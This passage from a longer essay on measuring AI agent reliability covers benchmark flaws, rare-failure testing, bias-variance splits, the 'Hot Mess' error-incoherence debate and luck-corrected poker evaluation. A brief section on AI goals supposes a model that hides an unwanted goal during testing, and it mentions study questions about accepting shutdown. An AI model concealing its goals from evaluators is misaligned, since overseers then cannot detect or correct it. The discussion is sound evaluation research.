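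The 59.4% figure covers only tasks that were difficult for o3, so it doesn't estimate the share of flawed tasks in the whole benchmark or among the 28 that Qwen3.6-27B never solved. It is still high enough that someone should inspect a task before counting repeated failures on it as evidence against a model. SWE-bench Pro, which OpenAI recommended as a replacement in February 2026, needs the same inspection. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI's follow-up audit, estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are also broken.

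### Failures too rare to find by repetition

Repeated runs are an inefficient way to measure the failure rate of an agent that almost always succeeds. The bound from the start of this section also applies with success and failure exchanged, so if n runs produce no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. For example, to show with 95% confidence that a car crashes less than once in 100 million miles, a manufacturer would have to drive about 300 million miles without a crash.

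Uesato and colleagues ran into this problem with a simulated humanoid. The median agent of the five they trained fell about once in 110,000 episodes. An evaluator who wanted a 95% chance of seeing at least one fall would need about 330,000 episodes, more than the 300,000 used for training. A test of 10,000 episodes would usually include no falls.

Their alternative uses failures from earlier in training, when the agents fell more often. A neural network learns from these episodes to predict the chance of a fall based on the starting posture. The evaluator then draws many starting postures, picks the one with the highest predicted risk and runs the agent from it. This method found a failure after a median of 33 episodes.

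The failures in such a search are deliberately frequent, so their raw share is not the agent's failure rate. To estimate the rate, Uesato and colleagues use importance sampling, which weights each failure by how much more often the test chose that starting condition than chance would have:

estimated failure rate = (1/n) Σ w_i · F_i

F_i is 1 if episode i fails and 0 otherwise, and w_i is the normal probability of the episode's starting condition divided by its probability in the test. If the test makes a posture 100 times as common, a fall from it counts as one hundredth of a failure. A poor predictor makes the estimate less precise, but the estimate is still correct on average as long as the test leaves out no condition that can cause a failure.

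The method searches for starting conditions that make failure likely. Suppose a humanoid falls once in 110,000 episodes. If the cause is a rare starting posture from which it always falls, the predictor can find that posture, and repeated runs from it will show a systematic error. But if an equally rare sequence of random events can make it fall from any posture, all postures carry the same risk and the search is no better than ordinary repetition. The method also depends on the finished agent failing in similar ways to its predecessors.

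### Ten attempts with a robot arm

Physical robots pose the opposite problem, because even common failures are hard to measure when every run takes time and manual work. In *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, Cowling (2026) tested a low-cost arm that had to pick up a green ball and drop it in a basket. Each attempt took minutes, and someone had to reset the scene by hand. The study divided 930 attempts among 82 trained versions of the arm's policy, so most versions got only about ten each.

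Five successes in ten attempts give a 95% confidence interval of 24% to 76% for the success rate. Cowling trained four copies of the SmolVLA policy on the same 200 demonstrations with different random seeds. In ten attempts per copy, the arm started to move 2, 3, 6 and 10 times. The intervals for the two extremes, 6% to 51% and 72% to 100%, don't overlap, so those copies probably differ. Ten attempts are too few to tell whether the copies with three and six starts differ. For another policy, ACT, the differences in success between seeds were consistent with chance.

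A standard set of ten attempts used ten different ball positions, so the success rate is an average over positions. With only one attempt at each, a failure could mean that the arm can never reach the ball there or that it was unlucky once. Ten attempts at a single position would separate these explanations better but would leave the other nine untested.

When there are few runs, how they fail can provide evidence that the success count doesn't. One version of Diffusion Policy succeeded in 3 of 110 attempts, and in 96% of attempts the arm never left its resting position. Its training demonstrations began with a pause before the operator moved. After Cowling cut these pauses from the training data, four retrained copies succeeded in 34 of 70 attempts, while their counterparts had succeeded in 2 of 40. This points to a systematic error from the training data. More attempts with the original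 policy would have measured the failure rate more precisely but not explained it.

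## What share of an agent's error is random?

The bias-variance split divides an agent's average squared error into a consistent part and a random part. Unlike the share of failures on mixed-outcome tasks, this split doesn't depend on the number of runs. Extra runs only make the estimates of both parts more precise.

### Splitting a squared error

Suppose a robot arm should stop 50 cm from its base. Its policy draws movements at random, and the arm stops at 52 cm half the time and at 54 cm the other half. The squared errors are 4 and 16, which average 10. The average stopping point, 53 cm, misses the target by 3 cm, and every stop is 1 cm away from that point. The squares of these distances, 9 and 1, add up to 10, so 90% of the average squared error is systematic and 10% is random.

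In general, let y be the target, f the result of one run and f̄ the average result over runs. Then

E[(y − f)²] = (y − f̄)² + E[(f − f̄)²]

where E stands for the average over runs. To derive this, write y − f as (y − f̄) + (f̄ − f) and square it. The cross term, 2(y − f̄)(f̄ − f), averages to zero because f is on average equal to f̄. The first term on the right is the squared bias and the second is the variance. The bias, y − f̄, is the systematic error as defined earlier.

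Textbooks usually apply this split to a training method. They average over many models trained with different data or seeds, so the variance measures how much the result depends on the training run. For an agent in use, the model is fixed and the average covers only its random draws at run time. If an unlucky training seed produced a poor model, the added error counts as variance in the textbook split but as bias in the run-time split, because averaging over more runs of that model won't remove it.

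### One task with two outcomes

When an agent either passes or fails a task, the target is 1 and the average result is the success probability p. The split then becomes

- error: 1 − p
- squared bias: (1 − p)²
- variance: p(1 − p)

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, call the variance divided by the error the agent's error-incoherence. For a single pass-or-fail task it is simply p:

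| Success probability | Error | Squared bias | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 10% |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 90% |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.0099 | 99% |

A nearly reliable agent therefore scores as highly incoherent, and an agent that almost always fails scores as coherent. The score describes the agent's failures, not the agent as a whole. When an agent with p = 0.99 fails, the outcome is far from its usual result.

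The random share also depends on whether the error is squared. Without squaring, all of the file-tidying agent's error is systematic, because its average shortfall of 0.1 equals its failure rate. With squaring, the systematic part is only 0.01 out of a total of 0.1, so 90% of the error is random. Both calculations are correct, so a statement that an agent's failures are "mostly random" means little unless it specifies the measure.

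### A hundred tasks

For a set of tasks, error-incoherence is the sum of the variances divided by the sum of the errors. Suppose an agent always solves 50 tasks, never solves 20 and solves 30 half the time:

| Number of tasks | p | Total error | Total squared bias | Total variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | 0 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| 30 | 0.5 | 15 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| 100 | | 35 | 27.5 | 7.5 |

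Variance is 7.5 out of 35, so error-incoherence is 21%. However, 15 of every 35 failures, or 43%, occur on tasks that the agent can solve. A retry on these tasks works half the time, so the chance that a second attempt succeeds after a randomly chosen failure is also 21%. If an evaluator runs each task exactly twice, on average 21% of the failures will be on tasks with one success and one failure. With more runs, the share of failures on tasks with mixed outcomes rises towards 43%, while error-incoherence stays at 21%.

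Shen and colleagues' main coding agent, Qwen3.6-27B, succeeded on its next run 17% of the time after one failure, so its error-incoherence on those 150 tasks is 17%. Estimating this from the observed variance requires a correction, because the n runs on a task deviate less from their own average than from the true p, which makes the variance too small by a factor of (n − 1)/n on average. Without the correction, the eight runs per task would give 15%.

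Error-incoherence can also rise without any increase in randomness. If developers change the agent so that it always solves ten of the 20 tasks it never solved before, the total error falls to 25, the variance stays at 7.5, and error-incoherence rises from 21% to 30%. If they instead raise p from 0.5 to 0.9 on the 30 mixed tasks, overall error-incoherence falls to 12%, even though it rises from 50% to 90% on each of those tasks. The overall figure falls because the mixed tasks now produce few failures and so contribute little to the total error.

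### How Hägele and colleagues measured it

Hägele and colleagues asked whether advanced AI systems are more likely to fail by consistently pursuing a wrong goal or by behaving erratically. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters. The tasks were multiple-choice questions on science (GPQA) and general knowledge (MMLU), SWE-bench Verified, and a set of questions about AI safety, such as whether the model would accept being disconnected. They took at least 30 samples per question. In a check with o3-mini on GPQA, averages over all questions stabilized after about 30 samples, though estimates for single questions may need more.

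On SWE-bench they scored each automatic test separately. If a task has T tests, the agent makes R runs, y_rj is 1 when run r passes test j, and ȳ_j is the share of runs that pass it, then

(1/RT) Σ_r Σ_j (1 − y_rj)² = (1/T) Σ_j (1 − ȳ_j)² + (1/RT) Σ_r Σ_j (y_rj − ȳ_j)²

Suppose a task has ten tests. The agent's code always passes eight, passes the ninth half the time and never passes the tenth. The agent never solves the task, so if we scored only whole tasks as pass or fail, none of its error would count as random. By the formula above, the error is 0.15 and the variance is 0.025, so 17% of the error is random. The study's SWE-bench values are therefore not comparable with the 17% for Qwen3.6-27B, which is based on whole tasks.

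For the multiple-choice tests, Hägele and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4 and the two OpenAI models to write down a probability for each option, which let the models express doubt. The error is the cross-entropy, −ln f(y), where f(y) is the probability that the model gives to the right option. It splits as follows:

E[−ln f(y)] = −ln f̄(y) + E[D(f̄ ‖ f)]

D is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P ln(P/Q), which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. f̄ is the geometric mean of the sampled probabilities, rescaled to add up to 1. If a model choosing between two options gives the correct one a probability of 0.9 in one sample and 0.1 in the next, the average error is 1.20. f̄ gives each option a probability of 0.5, so the bias term is 0.69 and the variance term is 0.51, or 42% of the error.

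Hägele and colleagues found the same trends with the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors of all the probabilities, but the levels can differ greatly between versions. For a model that guesses blindly among four options and puts all its probability on its guess, error-incoherence is 25% if the evaluator only records right or wrong answers, 50% with the Brier score and about 93% with the KL version. (The last figure depends on a constant, 10⁻¹², that Hägele and colleagues add to each probability to avoid taking the logarithm of zero.) Although no model could be more random than this one, at least half of its error counts as bias in two of the three versions. A trend within one version can be informative, but a figure such as "60% of the errors are random" is meaningless unless the reader knows which version produced it.

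They also considered the simplest measure, which compares each answer with the model's most common one. Under this measure, variance can reduce the error. If the most common answer is wrong but the model gives the right one in 40% of samples, its error rate is 60%, compared with 100% if it always gave the most common answer. Because the variance then enters the sum with a minus sign, they report no error-incoherence for this measure.

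### Not all of the variance is sampling noise

On GPQA and MMLU, the samples differed in more than their random draws. Hägele and colleagues put worked examples in front of each question, and used ten different sets of examples with three samples for each set. The total variance therefore has two sources:

total variance = average variance within a prompt + variance between the prompts' averages

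Only the first term is sampling noise. A model that always answers correctly with seven of the ten prompts and always incorrectly with the other three has p = 0.7 and a variance of 0.21, but none of that variance comes from sampling. Hägele and colleagues counted separately how often new samples and new examples changed an answer, but their main results combine the two. On the other benchmarks, only the random seed changed between samples.

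Error-incoherence also depends on the decoder settings. The Qwen3 models ran at temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.95. With greedy decoding on a fully repeatable system, any model that makes mistakes would have an error-incoherence of zero.

### Longer reasoning goes with more random errors

Hägele and colleagues sorted the questions by the average length of a model's reasoning, or for SWE-bench by the average number of actions, and divided them into equal groups. Error-incoherence rose with length for all the frontier models and tasks they measured. On SWE-bench, o3-mini's error-incoherence started lowest and rose most steeply, while o4-mini's started higher and rose less. On GPQA, Qwen3 models of different sizes had almost the same error-incoherence at a given length, although the larger ones answered more questions correctly.

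Models reason longer about harder questions, so difficulty may explain the trend. Lower accuracy alone would not. If every question in a group had the same success rate p, a harder group would have a lower p and, in the pass-or-fail version, a lower error-incoherence. Error-incoherence rose instead, which suggests that the models' errors on hard questions resemble guesses, and that fixed misconceptions account for more of their errors on easy ones.

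To remove the effect of difficulty, Hägele and colleagues compared samples of the same question, splitting them at the median length and calculating error-incoherence for each half. On both GPQA and SWE-bench, error-incoherence was substantially higher in the longer half, while accuracy barely differed. Error-incoherence can differ even when accuracy is the same. Suppose the short samples are always right on one question and always wrong on another, while the long samples are right half the time on both. Accuracy is 50% in each half, but error-incoherence is zero for the short samples and 50% for the long ones.

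This comparison rules out the simplest objection, but it doesn't prove that long reasoning causes erratic answers. For some questions, a short argument may support only one answer while a long argument can support several. The longer samples would then vary more because of the question, whichever model answered it. On GPQA, some sets of worked examples may also have led to both longer reasoning and different answers. On SWE-bench, Hägele and colleagues stopped runs after 250 messages or one hour and scored them as if the agent had changed nothing. These runs mostly fall into the longer half and could increase its variance.

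Hägele and colleagues' experiment with reasoning budgets, a setting that lets a model think longer, provides better evidence about cause. Larger budgets raised accuracy on GPQA and slightly lowered error-incoherence for every model except Claude Sonnet 4. If length itself made answers erratic, larger budgets should have raised incoherence. It is more plausible that a model reasons for an unusually long time when it has run into trouble, and that the trouble also makes its answer unpredictable. Hägele and colleagues did not investigate the mechanism, but they suspect that larger budgets help because the model has more room to correct itself.

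Averaging had a much larger effect than the budgets. Hägele and colleagues drew 320 samples per GPQA question from o4-mini and averaged the stated probabilities over groups of up to 32. Under the Brier score, variance fell in inverse proportion to group size and bias stayed the same, as theory predicts for independent samples. If variance made up half the error of a single sample, it would make up only 3% of the error of an average over 32. Voting among answers works differently and can increase error on questions where the right answer is in the minority. Hägele and colleagues note that averaging is impractical for agents whose actions change the world, because the agent usually can't return to the earlier state and try again.

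### Larger models

The results for model size are less clear. Hägele and colleagues grouped the MMLU questions by how long the largest Qwen3 model reasoned about them. Larger models had lower error-incoherence on easy questions, but on the hardest questions it tended to rise with size, a trend the researchers call noisy. Bias and variance both shrank as models grew, but variance shrank more slowly on hard questions. The Gemma 3 models showed the same pattern on MMLU, while Llama 3 did not show the rise on the hardest questions.

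Changes in accuracy could make error-incoherence rise or fall with model size. If a larger model raises p from 0.2 to 0.5 on every hard question, its pass-or-fail error-incoherence rises from 20% to 50%. On easy questions, a few faulty answer keys can reverse the trend. Suppose two of 100 keys are wrong, so a good model is always marked wrong on those questions. If a small model has p = 0.9 on the other 98, its error-incoherence is 75%. A larger model with p = 0.99 makes so few real mistakes that the two faulty questions account for most of its error, and its error-incoherence is 33%. Hägele and colleagues assume that all the answer keys are correct, so they would count such faults as bias in the model. How much this contributed to their results is unknown.

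They also trained small transformers, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate an optimiser, a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a function. Larger transformers came closer to the lowest point, and bias fell faster than variance as size increased. But the models always chose the most probable output at each step, so the variance came from the 4,096 different starting points, not from sampling. The experiment therefore doesn't measure how much a model varies when it repeats a task.

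Hägele and colleagues summarise these results by writing that larger models are more incoherent "in several settings". In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, LessWrong user RobertM objects that this emphasis is selective, since coherence stayed the same or increased with size in most of the experiments. Gemma 3 models became less incoherent with size on four of the five groups of questions. In their revised blog post, Hägele and colleagues describe the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as inconsistent, which fits the data better.

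### What the ratio leaves out

RobertM also criticizes the measure itself. If a model has a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001, more than 99.9% of its error is random, but you can't tell from that ratio that it hardly makes any errors. A broken model that gives the same answer to every question, meanwhile, counts as perfectly coherent. Hägele and colleagues reply that they chose a ratio on purpose, to separate the kind of error from its frequency. That is reasonable for a study of how models fail, but someone deciding whether to use an agent needs the bias and the variance themselves. In the earlier example of 100 tasks, fixing ten tasks would look like a setback to anyone who saw only the ratio.

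Part of the dispute was about the word "incoherence", the first version of the paper's name for the measure, which many readers took to mean muddled thinking or the lack of a stable goal. In the discussion below RobertM's critique, one of the paper's authors agreed that the word had caused confusion and offered "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more exact name. The authors changed the term to "error-incoherence" in the paper and the blog post. The measure compares the results of separate runs and doesn't show whether the errors within one run fit together. An agent that persistently followed one strange plan today and a different one tomorrow would score as highly incoherent.

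The larger disagreement is over what the results imply about goals. Hägele and colleagues expect the failures of advanced AI to resemble industrial accidents more often than the steady pursuit of a goal nobody intended. RobertM replies that an error due to a lack of ability is no evidence of what a model is inclined to do. A model that always gets the same chemistry question wrong has a bias, but it isn't pursuing a wrong goal. GPQA, MMLU and SWE-bench mostly measure ability, so errors on them are weak evidence about goals, whatever share of those errors is random. A model that concealed an unwanted goal during testing wouldn't show it in either the random or the systematic part of its error.

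Hägele and colleagues accept some of these limits. They note that bias can come from a badly specified training objective as well as from a model's failure to follow its objective, but they believe the first source played no meaningful role in their tasks. In the revised blog post, they call the results "a piece of evidence" and concede that a measure that requires a known right answer is of little use for hidden or open-ended goals. Kinne (2026), in *The Blind Spot in AI Safety*, expects their claim to enter discussions about governance and argues that it needs closer scrutiny first.

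A high share of variance also doesn't mean the failures have a random cause. The forum post *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* points out that an agent may forget an instruction in a long history, fail to look up something it needs, or weigh its priorities wrongly. Any of these can make the agent fail in some runs and not others. The post proposes rerunning the failed cases with the forgotten instruction placed just before the decision. If the agent then succeeds reliably, the remedy is better handling of long histories, even though the original failures counted as variance. The post predicts that most of the measured incoherence comes from forgotten information, but offers no data.

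### Robot movements

The split is easier to interpret when an action is a quantity. Su, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *ReRead*, studied Fast-WAM, a policy for two-armed robots that turns random numbers into a planned sequence of movements. They compared its plans with those of an expert in the same situations. The expert may act differently at moments that look alike to the policy, so the error has a third part:

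E‖A − A\*‖² = E‖A − μ‖² + E‖μ − μ\*‖² + E‖μ\* − A\*‖²

Here A is the policy's action, A\* is the expert's, and μ and μ\* are their averages given the policy's current observation. The three terms are the sampling variance, the squared bias and the variance of the target. The cross terms vanish because the policy's random numbers are independent of the expert's choice.

Sampling noise explains very little of Fast-WAM's error. Su and colleagues drew six plans from the policy at each decision along 22 expert demonstrations, taken from the 11 simulated tasks on which it does worst. The average squared error was 20.48 × 10⁻⁴, of which sampling variance made up 0.86 × 10⁻⁴, or 4.2%. Averaging the six plans should remove five sixths of that variance, and the error did fall by 3.5%, to 19.76 × 10⁻⁴.

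The other 96% is bias and target variance. Su and colleagues did not estimate these separately, but another of their experiments gives an idea of the proportions. They left the policy unchanged and trained a second network to correct its plans, using only the plan and stored results of the policy's internal calculations, without images. With the results from the current decision alone, this network reduced the error to 7.61. No correction based on the current situation can push the error below the target variance, so the target variance is probably no more than about 7.6, which leaves at least 12 of the 20.48 for bias. When the network also received the results from the two previous decisions, the error fell to 1.49. The policy's calculations apparently contained most of the information it needed, but it did not turn this information into the right movement.

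These figures measure movement error, not task failure. The correction removed 92% of the movement error but raised Fast-WAM's success rate on the 11 tasks only from 73.5% to 81.5%. In the first measurement, every decision also started from a point on an expert's path, so the robot's earlier errors did not carry over into later decisions. In a complete run, a small random deviation could still determine whether the gripper catches the edge of a cup.

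Squared error can penalise harmless variation. Suppose a robot must pass an obstacle, and the expert goes left (−1) or right (+1) equally often. A policy that also picks a side at random has no bias. Its expected squared error is 2, made up of a sampling variance of 1 and a target variance of 1, so half of its error is sampling noise even though every path it takes is good. Averaging its plans would cut the error to 1 but steer the robot into the obstacle.

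## How can luck be subtracted from the result of a run?

The bias-variance split needs many runs, and its variance term mixes the agent's own random draws with every other source of randomness. An evaluator who knows the value at each point of a run, meaning the expected final result from there, can divide a single result into the agent's average result, the luck of its draws and the luck of the environment. Poker researchers use approximate values in the same way to measure players' performance from far fewer hands.

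### Following the value through a run

Let Q(h_t, a) be the expected result if the agent takes action a after history h_t and then continues as usual. Each step changes the value V(h_t) twice, once when the agent acts and once when the observation arrives:

- advantage of the action: A_{t+1} = Q(h_t, a_{t+1}) − V(h_t)
- surprise from the environment: B_{t+1} = V(h_{t+1}) − Q(h_t, a_{t+1})

If we add the two, Q cancels and V(h_{t+1}) − V(h_t) remains. Over a whole run, every value in the middle appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so only the last and the first are left. (Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum.) The last value is the outcome Y and the first is the success probability p, so

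Y = p + Σ A_t + Σ B_t

Suppose a coding agent's success probability goes from 0.8 to 0.9, then to 0.3 and finally to 0:

| Step | Value before | After the action | After the observation | Advantage | Surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opens the right file | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | +0.1 | 0 |
| Starts a slow test, and the server goes down | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.3 | −0.1 | −0.5 |
| Submits a wrong patch | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | −0.3 | 0 |
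| Whole run | | | | −0.3 | −0.5 |

The result is 0 = 0.8 − 0.3 − 0.5. The four values alone would show a large loss at the second step, but not that the server caused most of it.

Advantages average to zero under the agent's own policy, because V is the average of Q over the agent's action probabilities:

Σ_a π(a | h) A(h, a) = Σ_a π(a | h) Q(h, a) − V(h) = 0

For example, before the last step the agent might submit the wrong patch with probability 0.4, or run another test with probability 0.6 and then succeed half the time. The value at that point is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, so the advantages are −0.3 for the patch and +0.2 for the test, which average to zero when weighted by the probabilities of the two actions. The surprises also average to zero over everything the environment might have returned. Σ A_t is therefore the luck in the agent's sampled actions, which can be large in one run but averages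 to zero.

An action that the agent always takes has an advantage of zero, however bad it is. If the agent submitted the wrong patch every time it reached the last step, its value at that step would already be 0 before it submitted. Consistent mistakes therefore lower p instead of producing a negative advantage.

### What a better policy would have achieved

To measure consistent mistakes, we can compare p with p\*, the success probability of the best possible policy that has the same information and the same actions:

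Y = p\* − (p\* − p) + Σ A_t + Σ B_t

If the best policy would solve the coding task 95% of the time, the failed run's score can be written as 0 = 0.95 − 0.15 − 0.3 − 0.5. The gap of 0.15 is the systematic part and is the same in every run. It is smaller than 1 − p, the shortfall from a perfect score, because it excludes failures that no policy could avoid.

The gap includes the average cost of sampling. If π′ is the greedy version of the policy, then

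p\* − p = [p\* − p(π′)] + [p(π′) − p]

and the second bracket is that cost. On the cliff, it makes up the whole gap of about 39 points for Q-learning's agent, whose greedy version takes the best route. Sarsa's agent has a gap of about 9 points, 5 from sampling and 4 from its longer route.

### When is an advantage skill?

Pan and Schölkopf derive the same identity for games with rewards at every step. They treat the environment as a second player, "nature", whose advantages are the surprises B. They call the agent's own advantages "skill", although for a fixed policy these vary only because of sampling noise.

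The name makes more sense when two policies are compared. If policy μ chooses the actions but we still measure them with the values of policy π, the advantages no longer have to average to zero:

p(μ) = p(π) + E_μ[Σ A_t^π]

One good draw by the same agent is luck, but a policy that regularly picks actions with positive advantages is better than π.

Pan and Schölkopf use the identity to train networks that estimate V, A and B together, by making its two sides match as closely as possible. The identity holds whichever policy chose the actions, so an agent can learn from runs recorded by older versions of itself. The advantages must average to zero under the current policy and the surprises over the environment's possible responses. Since the probabilities of those responses are usually unknown, an additional network sorts the responses into 16 types and estimates how likely each type is.

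They tested the method on five simplified Atari games, with 20 training seeds per setting and 10 million frames of training. These are the average scores when the agents learned from sequences of 32 steps:

| Game | Environment | No correction | Advantages only | Advantages and surprises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | random | 2.0 | 215.4 | 268.9 |
| Freeway | random | 8.2 | 58.8 | 62.9 |
| Seaquest | random | 4.0 | 821.6 | 1,225.3 |
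| Breakout | deterministic | 3,179 | 8,120 | 7,372 |
| Space Invaders | deterministic | 308 | 12,560 | 14,970 |

The surprise terms helped in all three random games, and the difference in Breakout is within the noise. The gain in Space Invaders is unexpected, because nothing in that game is random once it starts. Pan and Schölkopf attribute it to the agent not seeing everything that determines what happens next, which makes some events look random to it. What counts as a surprise therefore depends on what the agent can observe. The split helped agents learn, but training took about 15 hours instead of 2, and the experiments didn't test whether the split correctly assigns the luck in a single run.

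### Dividing the variance between agent and environment

Each advantage and each surprise averages to zero whatever happened before it, so the cross terms vanish when we square the identity and take the average:

Var(Y) = E[Σ A_t²] + E[Σ B_t²]

The first term is the variance from sampling, and the second is the variance from the environment. Suppose the file-tidying agent draws the harmful command with probability 0.1, and a server outage then ruins one run in five. The agent succeeds with probability 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, so the variance of the outcome is 0.72 × 0.28 = 0.2016. The agent's draw contributes 0.0576 of this, or 29%, and the outage contributes 0.144.

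The percentages depend partly on the order of events. If the outage comes before the agent's choice, the total stays the same but the agent's share rises to 36%. The run succeeds only if the agent chooses the right command and the server works, so the two events have a joint effect of 0.0144, which counts towards whichever comes later.

In *Variance decompositions for extensive-form games*, Cloud and Laber (2020) leave the joint effect out of the share they assign to chance. They measure how much the expected result varies with the chance events alone, averaged over everything the players might do. For the outage, this gives 0.1296 in either order. They applied the method to about 150,000 hands of poker against the program DeepStack, using a neural network to predict a player's profit from the cards. For most players, the cards explained between 0% and 2% of the variance in profit.

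The low poker figure means that the cards alone seldom give either player much of an advantage, compared with the large swings that cards and random betting produce together. Luck may still matter in poker, because the measure can be low even when luck decides the result. Cloud and Laber point out that rock-paper-scissors has no chance events, yet the result is pure luck when both players choose at random. Their measure would still give zero if a die replaced one of the players, because no throw favours either side on average. The network may also have missed part of the cards' effect, which would make the poker estimate too low.

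Cloud and Laber also propose a third component for skill, the variance explained by the players' ratings. This component depends on who is playing, and it is zero when all the players have the same rating. The influence of chance also depends on the players. *Seeding for Success (2025)* found that, when equally strong agents played tabletop games, the game's built-in randomness skewed the expected result of a single game more as the agents became more skilled. Stronger players presumably make fewer mistakes that would cancel out a lucky start.

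### Correcting for the cards

If we move the luck to the other side, the identity becomes

Y − Σ A_t − Σ B_t = p

so the failed coding run would count as 0 + 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8. With exact values, every run gives exactly p. That would be pointless, since anyone who has exact values already knows p, but approximate values work as well.

Zinkevich, Bowling and colleagues (2006), in *Optimal Unbiased Estimators for Evaluating Agent Performance*, proved this for any random event with known probabilities. If k(e) is the probability of event e and v(e) is a guess at the value after it, the corrected result is

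Y + Σ over known events [Σ_e k(e) v(e) − v(observed event)]

Each bracket averages to zero even if v is a poor guess, so the correction adds no bias. The variance is smallest when v is exact and only slightly larger when v is nearly right.

They illustrate the idea with a poker hand between Alice, who holds two jacks, and Bob, who holds a six and a five. The first three shared cards include two sixes, and Bob wins nine small bets. They judge that Alice still outplayed him, because she was unlucky with the shared cards and held back on the last one, losing one big bet less than a typical player would have.

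They used DIVAT, a tool that calculates v by assuming that both players follow a simple fixed betting policy. In a match of 70,000 hands that a program played against itself, DIVAT reduced the standard deviation from 4.9 to 2.1 small bets per hand. By their calculation, an uncorrected match would need 5.7 times as many hands to reach the same precision. A later tool, MIVAT, can instead learn v from recorded hands, but both tools correct only for luck in the cards.

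Another earlier method uses the evaluator's knowledge of a player's strategy. An opponent who cannot see the player's cards would have acted the same way if the player had held different ones. The evaluator can therefore average the result over all the hands the player might have held, weighting each by how likely the player would have been to bet the same way with it. These alternative hands are called imaginary observations.

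### Correcting for the agent's own draws

Luck in poker comes from the players' actions as well as the cards, because good players randomize their actions. AIVAT combines MIVAT's corrections with imaginary observations and adds a correction for each action of a player whose strategy the evaluator knows.

Suppose a program raises with probability 0.25 and calls with probability 0.75. The evaluator estimates that a raise is worth 10 chips and a call 2. The mean is

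0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 2 = 4

The evaluator subtracts 6 chips from the program's result if it raises and adds 2 if it calls. A program that raises and wins 13 chips gets credit for 7. The average correction is 0.25 × (−6) + 0.75 × 2 = 0.

Errors in the evaluator's estimates don't bias the result, but they can make it noisier. If the evaluator values a raise at 20 chips, the corrections become −13.5 and +4.5, which still average to zero. But if the true values are 10 for raising and 2 for calling, this decision adds a variance of 18.75, compared with 12 without any correction. In this example, the correction reduces the variance only if the estimated difference between raising and calling is between 0 and 16 chips.

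Wrong probabilities are worse because they bias the result. If the program actually raises half the time, the original corrections average −2 chips, and the program looks weaker than it is. AIVAT therefore doesn't correct for the actions of opponents whose strategy is unknown.

### How many hands it saves

*AIVAT* reports a test with one million hands of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, in which a program played against itself. The last column follows from the standard deviations, because the number of hands needed for a given precision is proportional to the variance:

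| Method | Standard deviation in chips per hand | Hands needed |
|---|---|---|
| Chips won | 25.96 | 100% |
| MIVAT | 21.29 | 67% |
| MIVAT with imaginary observations | 16.07 | 38% |
| AIVAT | 8.10 | 10% |

The standard deviation fell by just over 68%, which is equivalent to the paper's claim that less than a tenth as many hands are needed. The values came from a heavily simplified version of the game in which most card combinations were indistinguishable, so better values might reduce the number of hands further.

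In Leduc hold'em, a small version of poker used in research, nearly exact values reduced the standard deviation by 99.8% when the evaluator knew one player's strategy. When the opponent called or raised at random, the values were no longer accurate. The standard deviation then fell from 5.76 chips to 1.44 when the evaluator knew only the stronger player's strategy, but only to 1.78 when it knew both. Knowing both strategies allows more corrections, which can add noise if the values are wrong.

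Correcting for luck turned a measured loss into an estimated win for Pluribus, a poker program that played 10,000 hands against human professionals. Pluribus lost 70 thousandths of a big blind (a forced bet) per hand, with a standard error of 88. After correction with AIVAT, the estimate was a win of 48, with a standard error of 25. Reaching that precision without the correction would have taken about 12 times as many hands. The corrected win is only about 1.9 standard errors above zero, but the raw loss is no evidence that Pluribus was the weaker player.

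*PokerSkill (2026)* uses the method to evaluate language models that play poker. It reports about 30 times less variance, so 5,000 hands give as precise a result as 150,000 uncorrected ones. Running the model costs 7 to 30 US cents per hand, so this saves at least $10,000. The correction relies on the opponent's known strategy, so luck from the language model's own sampling probably remains in the result.

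### Values chosen after the game

The corrections are guaranteed to average to zero only if the evaluator fixes the values before seeing the draws. An evaluator who has already seen the program raise could declare a raise worth 0 and a call worth 8. The mean would then be 6, and the program would gain 6 chips instead of losing 6.

*Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation* demonstrates this with the Pluribus hands. When the values were tuned to minimize the variance on those hands, all 14 players appeared to win more than two big blinds per hand, which is impossible because one player's win is another's loss. For each player, the values could also be tuned to "prove" with statistical significance either that the player had won or that the player had lost. The paper reports no known case of this mistake in a published evaluation, but older papers hadn't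 ruled it out.

The paper also suggests giving less weight to hands with uncertain values. This reduced the standard error from 99 to 75, so the same precision would take 43% fewer hands. That figure overstates the benefit, because the standard error was only 88 without any correction, and the saving relative to that is about 27%. The weights can introduce bias if they are related to the results, although the estimated bias was small here.

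An evaluator can update the values during an evaluation if they are learned only from earlier hands. *AV-AIVAT* (Li, Chen and Huang, 2026) does this and adds a rule for when to stop. In the paper's simulation of two equally strong agents, using an ordinary confidence interval and stopping at the first favourable result produced a false winner 61% of the time. The method instead uses confidence sequences, which are intervals wide enough to remain valid however often someone checks the results.

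On 71,439 hands played by 15 configurations of language-model agents, AIVAT reduced the variance by a median factor of 54. To reach a precision of one big blind, uncorrected results needed a median of 74 times as many hands with a confidence sequence that is valid only approximately, for large samples. With an exact one, they needed only 1.37 times as many. After t hands, the exact interval extends at least

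4B ln(2/α) / t

to either side, where B is the largest corrected result that the evaluator allows for and α is the accepted error rate. If B is 200 big blinds and α is 0.05, a precision of one big blind takes at least 2,950 hands, however little the results vary. The large saving therefore depends on accepting the approximation.

### What is missing for other language-model agents

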